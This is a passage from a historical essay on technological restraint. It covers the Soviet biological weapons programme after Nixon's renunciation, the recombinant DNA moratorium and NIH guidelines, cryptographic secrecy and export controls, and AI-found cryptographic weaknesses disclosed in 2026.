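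### Whether Soviet officials believed Nixon

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this a crude appeal to patriotism.

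Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the story was false but did not necessarily tell the people below them. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. Officials who doubted the story would also have struggled to disprove it. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, and the closure of an army laboratory would not have ruled that out.

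So some Soviet officials were probably mistaken, while others found it useful not to correct them. More access to American sites might have persuaded those who honestly doubted Nixon, but it would have done much less to persuade those whose budgets depended on an American threat.

An American deception operation made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim falsely that the United States had secretly kept its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deceivers had been too clever.

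Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have strengthened a belief Soviet officials already held. They also wrote that it might have led to a great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, Bangor Daily News reported. But two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists, and added that he had found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he had obtained.

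Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The interviews are stronger evidence, though people who took part in an illegal programme may not be frank about its origins. The two judgements are also closer than they look, because false reports may have enlarged one part of a programme that Soviet leaders would have expanded anyway. In 2016 Zilinskas listed six factors behind the expansion, and the deception was not one of them.

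### What the Soviet lead was worth

By the 1980s the Soviet Union had the world's most advanced biological weapons programme and the United States had no offensive programme. Anyone who predicted in 1969 that a rival would continue its own programme and take the lead was right.

The Soviet Union's gains are much harder to identify. Leitenberg concluded that its biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and found no evidence for reports of a long-range missile that could carry them. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners may have imagined using disease against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but they seem never to have had the means. Europe and China were the more realistic targets. Even in 1990, after nearly two decades of genetic research, the stockpile contained only older, unmodified strains.

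The Soviet Union could not use the weapons to deter or intimidate anyone either, because it had signed the Convention and had to hide them. They could have been valuable only as a surprise in a major war, and no such war happened.

That was partly luck, because NATO countries would have been badly prepared for a biological attack if war had come, and the consequences could have been catastrophic. The Soviet lead was dangerous even though it gained the Soviet Union nothing in peacetime. But an American biological arsenal would not have protected anyone from infection, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. NATO countries mainly lacked vaccines, other defences and good information about what the Soviet Union was doing, and Nixon's decision still allowed the United States to work on all of these.

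After the Soviet Union collapsed, *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warned of a serious danger that the programme's weapons or expertise would spread to other countries. According to Leitenberg, apparently almost no such spread had occurred by 2014. He credits Western aid with helping to convert many of the civilian facilities and open them to outsiders.

### If the American programme had continued

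The displacement claim holds in full only if the American decision also contributed to the Soviet expansion. No American weapons scientists moved to Moscow, and the Soviet Union was not waiting for the United States to withdraw before pursuing its own programme. It is harder to say whether Soviet leaders would have done less if the Americans had continued theirs.

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet programme followed the American example. In August 1967, when the American programme was at full strength, Soviet leaders issued a secret decree that reviewed its apparent success and called for matching preparations. Garthoff found the decree listed in an archive index but could not obtain the text. The Soviet military tended to copy new American weapons of every kind. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 could already be seen in the American programme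 before 1969.

The Soviet Union also appears to have copied technical details from American reports that the Pentagon carelessly made available in 1962 and 1972. In 2001 the American government reclassified many old documents, but it could not recall copies that had circulated for more than 35 years. If the American programme had continued, the Soviets would have had more to copy, and Smirnov would have had a better argument for expansion. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may instead have strengthened the Soviet officials who considered biological weapons useless, although they lost the argument.

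Two facts count against this reading. The Soviet programme was stagnating while the American one was at its height, so American activity was not enough to drive it. And once the United States had given up its programme, Soviet planners could hope for weapons that no enemy possessed or was prepared for, which may have made the investment more attractive. But genetic engineering arrived in the early 1970s independently of Nixon's announcement, and Soviet scientists wanted money for it, which explains the timing better than the announcement does.

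### What other countries did

In *The Biology of Doom* (1999), the writer Ed Regis called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others violated the treaty that followed. Tucker thought this too harsh. He argued that many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not made them less legitimate by giving up its own.

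By 2022 the Convention had 184 member states, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. That fits Tucker's view but doesn't prove it. Most of those countries would never have built biological weapons, and Soviet membership shows that signing can mean little. Iraq also had a programme, which United Nations inspectors forced it to disclose in 1995, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* (2022). The inspectors had powers that the Convention does not give to anyone.

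Still, Tucker's argument has a plausible mechanism. A government considering biological weapons in the 1970s could see that the richest military power had worked on them for about 25 years and then abandoned them. It would also have had to break a treaty or conspicuously stay out of it. If these two facts dissuaded even a few governments, they may have reduced the risk more than a Soviet lead in unused weapons increased it, but nobody has a good estimate of how many governments were dissuaded.

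### Learning first and then stopping

The United States took a middle course between going first and holding back, in which a country learns how a technology works and then gives it up. Nixon's advisers knew what they were giving up, and researchers working on defences could use what the weapons programme had found. The worry that poorer countries would use biological weapons as a substitute for an atomic bomb also rested partly on the trials, which had shown that the weapons worked.

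But the United States could not keep what it learned to itself. Soon after the Second World War Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the wartime American programme, published an article and a book on biological warfare. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. American research therefore helped to build up the Soviet programme, which later US restraint failed to stop. Building something to learn about it is also a poor option when the first success could be the disaster. Some biologists fear this with mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

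A country that plans to stop a weapons programme later must still be able to stop it then. Nixon could override the Pentagon because biological weapons were a small part of American strategy and nuclear weapons could serve the same purpose. In 1992 Yeltsin promised to abolish the Soviet programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts, and by September the American and British governments had concluded that the work was still going on.

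## Recombinant DNA: a pause, strict rules and then looser ones

In July 1974, a small group of leading American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA from one organism joined to DNA from another. When scientists put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein that an inserted gene encodes.

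The technique had not harmed anyone, but the biologists feared that it might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Strict rules replaced the pause in 1975 and 1976, and most of those rules were gone by the early 1980s. The first-mover argument has no better historical case, because researchers learned about the danger by doing the work and governments acted on what they learned. But the safeguards came before the evidence, and the evidence mostly led governments to loosen them.

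### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had to manage most of what followed.

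The technique soon became much easier. Mertz found that a newly isolated enzyme left the DNA it cut with "sticky" ends, which would join to any other DNA cut the same way. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to copy toad genes in bacteria. That summer, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

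Berg's committee published its letter in July 1974, asking scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. It asked them only to weigh carefully whether to join other animal DNA to such DNA. The committee also wanted the NIH to write guidelines and called an international meeting for early 1975.

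About 150 scientists attended that meeting in February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, who had helped to start the moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement that would let most experiments resume under safeguards, and only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

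### Working while the risk was unknown

Scientists at the conference had very little evidence about how dangerous any experiment was. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. They expected the estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve as scientists learned more.

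The NIH turned this idea into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, which Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 kept air flowing inwards through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

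The guidelines also required *biological containment*, an idea Brenner had promoted at Asilomar. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* kept in laboratories since the 1920s. For riskier experiments, scientists had to weaken it further so that it would probably die if it escaped, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or making it sensitive to sunlight and bile.

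Scientists could therefore start low-risk experiments almost at once, but for more worrying ones they had to find a more secure laboratory or a weaker bacterium. They gained experience from the safer work before attempting the rest. But some of the experiments that would have revealed most about the danger were the hardest to do under the rules. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar scheme had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the actual risks.

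Few laboratories met the P4 standard. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described a trailer behind barbed wire at the NIH, where scientists planned to begin "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses that summer. The NIH was also converting some of the germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which the United States had abandoned after Nixon's decision.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee for this research, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main problem with the guidelines may have been the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. People who proposed changes could seem to be breaking a fixed code. Collingridge would have seen this as a problem, because he wanted decisions to be easy to reverse.

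### The dispute in Cambridge

Residents near the laboratories had no vote at Asilomar. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 recombinant work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned of scientists breeding "Frankensteins", which Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* called inaccurate.

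The city appointed a review board whose members, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. During the dispute Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young biologist working with Harvard researchers, did her experiments at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, so even a city's moratorium displaced some work.

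Local restrictions did not drive the field away for long. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that developing local rules helped the industry operate there. Companies could presumably invest with more confidence once they knew what their neighbours would accept.

### What the NIH learned

The NIH's experts changed their minds about K-12 before anyone had finished the worst-case experiments. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Two British scientists had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb such details.

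Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA called introns, which an animal cell edits out before it makes the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so an animal gene that ended up in a bacterium by chance would probably not produce a working protein.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the most direct test of the danger. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in hamsters. Their team put its DNA into *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria. If the complete DNA of a known virus could not escape from the bacteria and infect a susceptible animal, then a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to cause disease.

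Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, the same team (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that viral DNA injected without bacteria was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected either, even at roughly a thousand times the dose that caused infection when injected.

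These results cover one virus and a weakened laboratory bacterium. The historian Susan Wright objects that the scientists who planned the risk experiments avoided more dangerous bacteria partly for political reasons. According to Grist, a transcript shows one of them acknowledging that known pathogens would make more scientific sense, and another saying, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. But the journal Science published the team's tumour tests on hamsters in September 1979.

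Testing a weakened bacterium was reasonable because most laboratories used one. The result was good evidence about those laboratories' experiments, but it could not show that the same work would be safe in bacteria that already caused disease.

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma team had published. It moved many experiments to lower containment levels and exempted those it judged safest. NIH officials may have known the early results, but the formal risk assessment programme began only in 1979. The NIH therefore seems to have based this first relaxation mainly on the Falmouth meeting, two later workshops on viruses and plant diseases, and several years of experiments without any known harm.

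The 1978 revision also set out a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, the public could comment, and the advisory committee debated it publicly. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, ethics or public health. For the next few years the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months, usually to loosen them.

### Evidence or commercial pressure

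Scientists and universities already had money at stake during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors, although both had signed Berg's letter. In April 1976 Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the campaign for private ownership and deregulation contributed to the relaxation of the rules. Wright, who traced the rise and fall of the controls in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), also argues that policy did not simply follow the scientific facts.

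But many scientists wanted looser rules for reasons that had little to do with business. Watson had called for an end to the moratorium before Genentech existed. By the start of 1979 Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had been among the first to urge caution, was complaining that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

The guidelines did not bind private companies. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 the NIH created a voluntary scheme for companies, and 51 of them had registered their safety committees by 1983. Companies still had reason to care about the guidelines, because they worked with university scientists and wanted to avoid a stricter law.

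Evidence probably did more than commercial pressure to decide whether the NIH relaxed its rules. The NIH would have found it very hard to relax them if mice had caught polyoma from the bacteria. The planners also worried about which bacteria to test, which suggests they thought the results mattered. Scientific ambition and money probably had more influence on how quickly the rules changed and on which dangers anyone tested.

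### The race to make insulin

People with diabetes relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, so bacteria that made human insulin would be valuable. Three American groups competed to create them: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, Howard Goodman's at UCSF and Boyer's at Genentech. Their race is a test of whether strict rules drive research to more permissive countries.

The rules required a P4 laboratory for copying the natural human insulin gene. In September 1978 Gilbert's group took its materials to one at Porton Down, the British government's centre for research on defence against germ warfare. The group went abroad to comply with strict containment rules, not to escape them. After several weeks they found that they had copied a rat gene, apparently because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. Three months later the NIH began relaxing its rules for work on animal genes.

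While trying to copy the rat insulin gene, Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher in Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, used a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. The laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February 1977 but kept working with the bacteria for about another month, and later destroyed them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Competition weakened compliance, even though the work stayed in the United States.

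Boyer found a legal way around the problem. The strictest rules covered natural DNA from animals and viruses, because it might carry unknown and dangerous fragments. Genentech hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from scratch, so they would know every part of it. One of them, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". They first made bacteria produce a simpler human hormone, somatostatin, in 1977. In September 1978 Genentech announced that its bacteria had made human insulin.

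The American rules therefore moved one team to Britain for a few weeks and helped an American company win the race. They also encouraged a method that avoided the hazard that had prompted the rules. Yi suggests that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

The rules shifted production much more in Germany. Hoechst, a chemical company in Frankfurt that had long made insulin from animals, applied in 1984 to build a plant that would make human insulin with modified bacteria. The American company Eli Lilly, which had licensed Genentech's method, had been selling such insulin since 1982. Hoechst spent years dealing with objections and partial permits. In November 1989 an administrative court stopped the project because no German law specifically allowed such plants.

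A new genetic engineering law took effect in July 1990, but Hoechst did not begin commercial production until 1998, 14 years after the company's application. Until then, Germans who used insulin from modified organisms bought it from companies that made it abroad. The German restriction displaced production but did not delay the technology worldwide.

It also taught people very little about safety. The NIH had issued containment recommendations for large-scale production in 1980 and had already reviewed industrial plans to make insulin. By 1984 regulators could draw on experience from production, which the scientists at Asilomar did not have.

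### Why the pause held

The 1974 moratorium held partly because it restricted so little. It covered two kinds of experiment for about seven months, and scientists could work on something else while they waited. Only a limited number of laboratories could do these experiments, and many of their leading scientists knew each other. Those who had called for the pause were giving up some of their own experiments, which made it harder to accuse them of holding back competitors.

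They also depended on a few public funders. The NIH was a major source of money for American molecular biology and supported some European laboratories too. It could enforce its later guidelines by threatening to withhold grants, much as the American government later used funding to limit stem-cell research. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried unauthorised gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. Even though the treatments took place abroad, the NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones.

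Scientists also could not easily go to another leading country with no restrictions. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party in 1974 to decide how to respond to Berg's letter, and Britain created a national advisory group in 1976. Walters thinks that several industrial countries later relaxed their controls roughly in parallel. The proposed moratorium on mirror organisms may need similar coordination. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) warns that an American halt alone could encourage scientists to move abroad.

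Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set recombinant research back by two or three years at most. Because the main countries acted together, much of that delay was probably worldwide. Scientists used the time to weaken their bacteria, test polyoma virus and write rules they could revise. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, so the delay may not have prevented any disaster. But nobody could have known that in 1975, and Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the conference by what happened afterwards.

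### What Asilomar left out

Berg drew up the invitation list himself, and almost everyone on it was a molecular biologist. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who would control the research, but did not. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation and an extension of the moratorium until there was a way to provide it. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks Asilomar's main legacy is this approach of scientists governing themselves, rather than any of its specific rules.

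The scientists had a practical reason to keep the agenda narrow, since they could barely agree on containment in the time they had. But the people an accident might affect had a legitimate interest in how much risk to accept. The Cambridge board showed that people with no training in biology could study the subject carefully and still let the work continue.

In his opening remarks, David Baltimore of MIT excluded human genetic engineering and military use from the discussion. Containment prevents accidents, but it does little to stop a government or a scientist who wants to make a dangerous organism. The Falmouth consensus and the polyoma tests were also about accidents. When the NIH relaxed its rules, it had evidence that ordinary research was safe but had learned almost nothing about deliberate misuse.

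At the end of the Asilomar conference, a spokesman for the five Soviet scientists there said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Two of the five came from the Moscow institute of Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who had promoted the secret Soviet weapons programme. They may have known nothing about the programme, and the conference was very unlikely to stop it.

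## Cryptography: secret knowledge, export limits and the discoveries of 2026

Cryptography is the design and breaking of codes that keep information private or prove who sent it. The research takes little more than mathematicians and computers, so there are no test explosions to detect and no special laboratories to close. Even so, intelligence agencies were well ahead of everyone else for much of the twentieth century, and they kept what they knew secret. Outsiders later made two of the same discoveries independently, so the length of those secret leads can be measured.

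### Two secret leads

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step by letting anyone lock a message with a key that the recipient has published, while only the recipient holds the key that opens it. Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* traces the idea to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published it in 1976. But James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had described it in a secret paper in 1970, and two of his colleagues soon found ways to make it work. GCHQ revealed this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

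The other discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a general way of attacking ciphers. IBM researchers found it in 1974 while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, appears to have already known about the technique.

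| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
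| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

GCHQ gained little from discovering the methods first. Its staff thought them too demanding for the computers of the time, and the systems that now protect online shopping are based on the published versions.

IBM's lead did produce a safeguard, as the first-mover argument predicts. Its designers chose the internal tables of DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, and IBM and the NSA agreed to keep the reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique, they found that DES resisted it unusually well. DES had therefore protected banks for years against an attack they didn't know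 about.

People who used other ciphers got no such help. The Japanese designers of FEAL, a 1987 cipher, did not know about the technique, and Biham and Shamir broke their cipher. A public warning in 1974 would have spared them the mistake, though it would also have helped anyone attacking ciphers already in use. Secret expertise also has gaps. DES had no special protection against another general technique, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published in 1993.

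Users of DES also had to trust the NSA, whose interests only partly matched theirs. According to the agency's declassified history, it wanted a 48-bit key, IBM had planned 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise left 256 times fewer keys than IBM's plan. Diffie and Hellman complained at the time that this was too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed they were right with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days. Because the design was secret, outsiders could not tell where the NSA had strengthened the cipher and where it had weakened it, and they also spent years suspecting the tables, which were sound.

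### Asking researchers to hold back

As academics took up cryptography, American officials tried to keep the results secret. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that its conferences might break the laws on arms exports. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders under patent law on the Wisconsin professor George Davida and a group of inventors in Seattle, but it withdrew both orders within months after protests.

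The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an agreement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

This arrangement restricted disclosure but not research, and even that limited restriction did not always work. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle. The company agreed, but copies had already gone out for comment, and the programmer John Gilmore got one and posted it on the internet.

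Unlike the biologists behind the recombinant DNA moratorium, the NSA was asking others for a restraint it did not practise itself. It also had much less money to withhold than the NIH, and a mathematician who lost a grant could carry on working.

### Export controls

American law treated encryption as a munition. Americans could study it and use it at home, but a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s the government made licences easy to get for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys elsewhere. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare computers to find one of the 40-bit keys in eight days.

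The export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Because the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters later published the program's code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers. Customs officers had no practical way to stop a file, though they can count AI chips, whose export the United States now restricts.

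Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and in 1996 a federal judge agreed that code is speech. The government moved most commercial encryption to milder rules that year and dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

### What the product surveys counted

Critics of the controls argued that American rules were handing the market to foreign companies. Lance Hoffman, David Balenson and colleagues gathered the best-known evidence in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999). They updated a list that Balenson's company had kept since the early 1990s, relying largely on what vendors published about their products. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany, Canada, Australia,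 Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. Some foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising, warning customers about red tape and weak encryption.

Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when American officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. Schneier asked readers of his blog and newsletter to suggest products. The team listed 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of these, Germany had the most, with 112, followed by Britain, Canada, France and Sweden.

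The counts show that a determined buyer could get encryption elsewhere, but they are much weaker evidence that the controls had moved the work abroad. Hoffman's team identified only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, as using one of the stronger ciphers. Neither team measured sales, so a browser with millions of users counts the same as a program with 50. Many of the foreign programmers would presumably have written their software regardless of American law.

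The 2016 figures don't fit the displacement claim well. Nearly two-thirds of the products were foreign 16 years after the United States had dropped most of its controls, so export controls aren't needed to explain a large foreign share. The number of foreign products also appears to have fallen by a third between the surveys, even though encryption spread almost everywhere in those years. The most likely explanation is that the two teams searched differently.

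Individual business decisions are better evidence. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened an office in Brisbane and hired two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, to write strong encryption that it could sell worldwide. Young and Hudson's earlier free software became the basis of OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers came to use. The export controls moved this work abroad, although an American company still owned the office.

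The controls may also have achieved part of their purpose. Most people abroad used American browsers and did not look for a foreign add-on, so the controls probably delayed their use of stronger encryption by several years. But researchers everywhere could still read the same papers.

### The weak encryption that stayed behind

The 40-bit products and similar ones were known as "export-grade" encryption. Web servers and browsers kept supporting it after the law that led to it had ended, so that they could communicate with old software, and programmers then forgot it was there.

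In March 2015 researchers announced that flaws in common software let attackers exploit leftover export-grade encryption, even when the user and the website would otherwise have used strong encryption. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's. Two months later another team found a related problem at about 8% of the million most popular secure sites. The flaws also exposed Americans, even though the export rules had never denied them strong encryption.

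The restriction became entrenched, as Collingridge feared technologies would, because engineers had built it into software that millions of people depended on. A requirement to build a worse product is harder to undo than a limit on who may receive it. Lawmakers could have reduced this risk by requiring companies to remove the weak versions once the rules changed.

### A defence built before the threat

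In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key systems in general use. Nobody has built such a machine, but cryptographers have designed replacements for those systems, and in 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition to choose among them. It finalised three "post-quantum" standards in 2024, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

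The first-mover argument does not fit this case well, because cryptographers needed only a published theorem to start work on a defence. The theorem described the danger precisely, but most of the harms people fear from new technologies have no comparable description.

Preparation for quantum computers included trying to break the candidate schemes. On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. ITWeb reports that the finding cut the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. HAWK was still a candidate, so no one had to replace anything.

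Organisations have been slower to install the new standards. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* reported Google's view that the world should be ready by 2029. Under Britain's timetable, the most important systems should move by 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

### The discoveries of November and December 2026

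Two separate sets of AI discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused them.

Anthropic published the results it considered harmless, which concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The company shared the work with outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, and released four papers on 30 November. By then there were false rumours that AI had broken the encryption that protects banking. The main result would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, researchers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

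The other discoveries are still secret. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency also asked them to list the cryptography they depend on and to plan for replacing hardware, some of which cannot be updated after purchase.

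The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

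On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the source. They said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. They also now plan to move to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

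Post-quantum encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, therefore also protected against a threat its designers did not have in mind. Whitehouse estimated that it already covered about 70% of British internet traffic.

The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. The companies' statement does not mention a pause, and AFP took it as a sign that they are continuing their tests.

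### Limiting research or limiting disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to a pause (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond, and welcomes closer work between the AI companies and security agencies, but she distinguishes these measures from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

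Other cryptographers agree. Blaze (2026) wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers". Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her article, have an obvious interest in avoiding a pause. These interests are a reason to check the argument, but they don't make it wrong.

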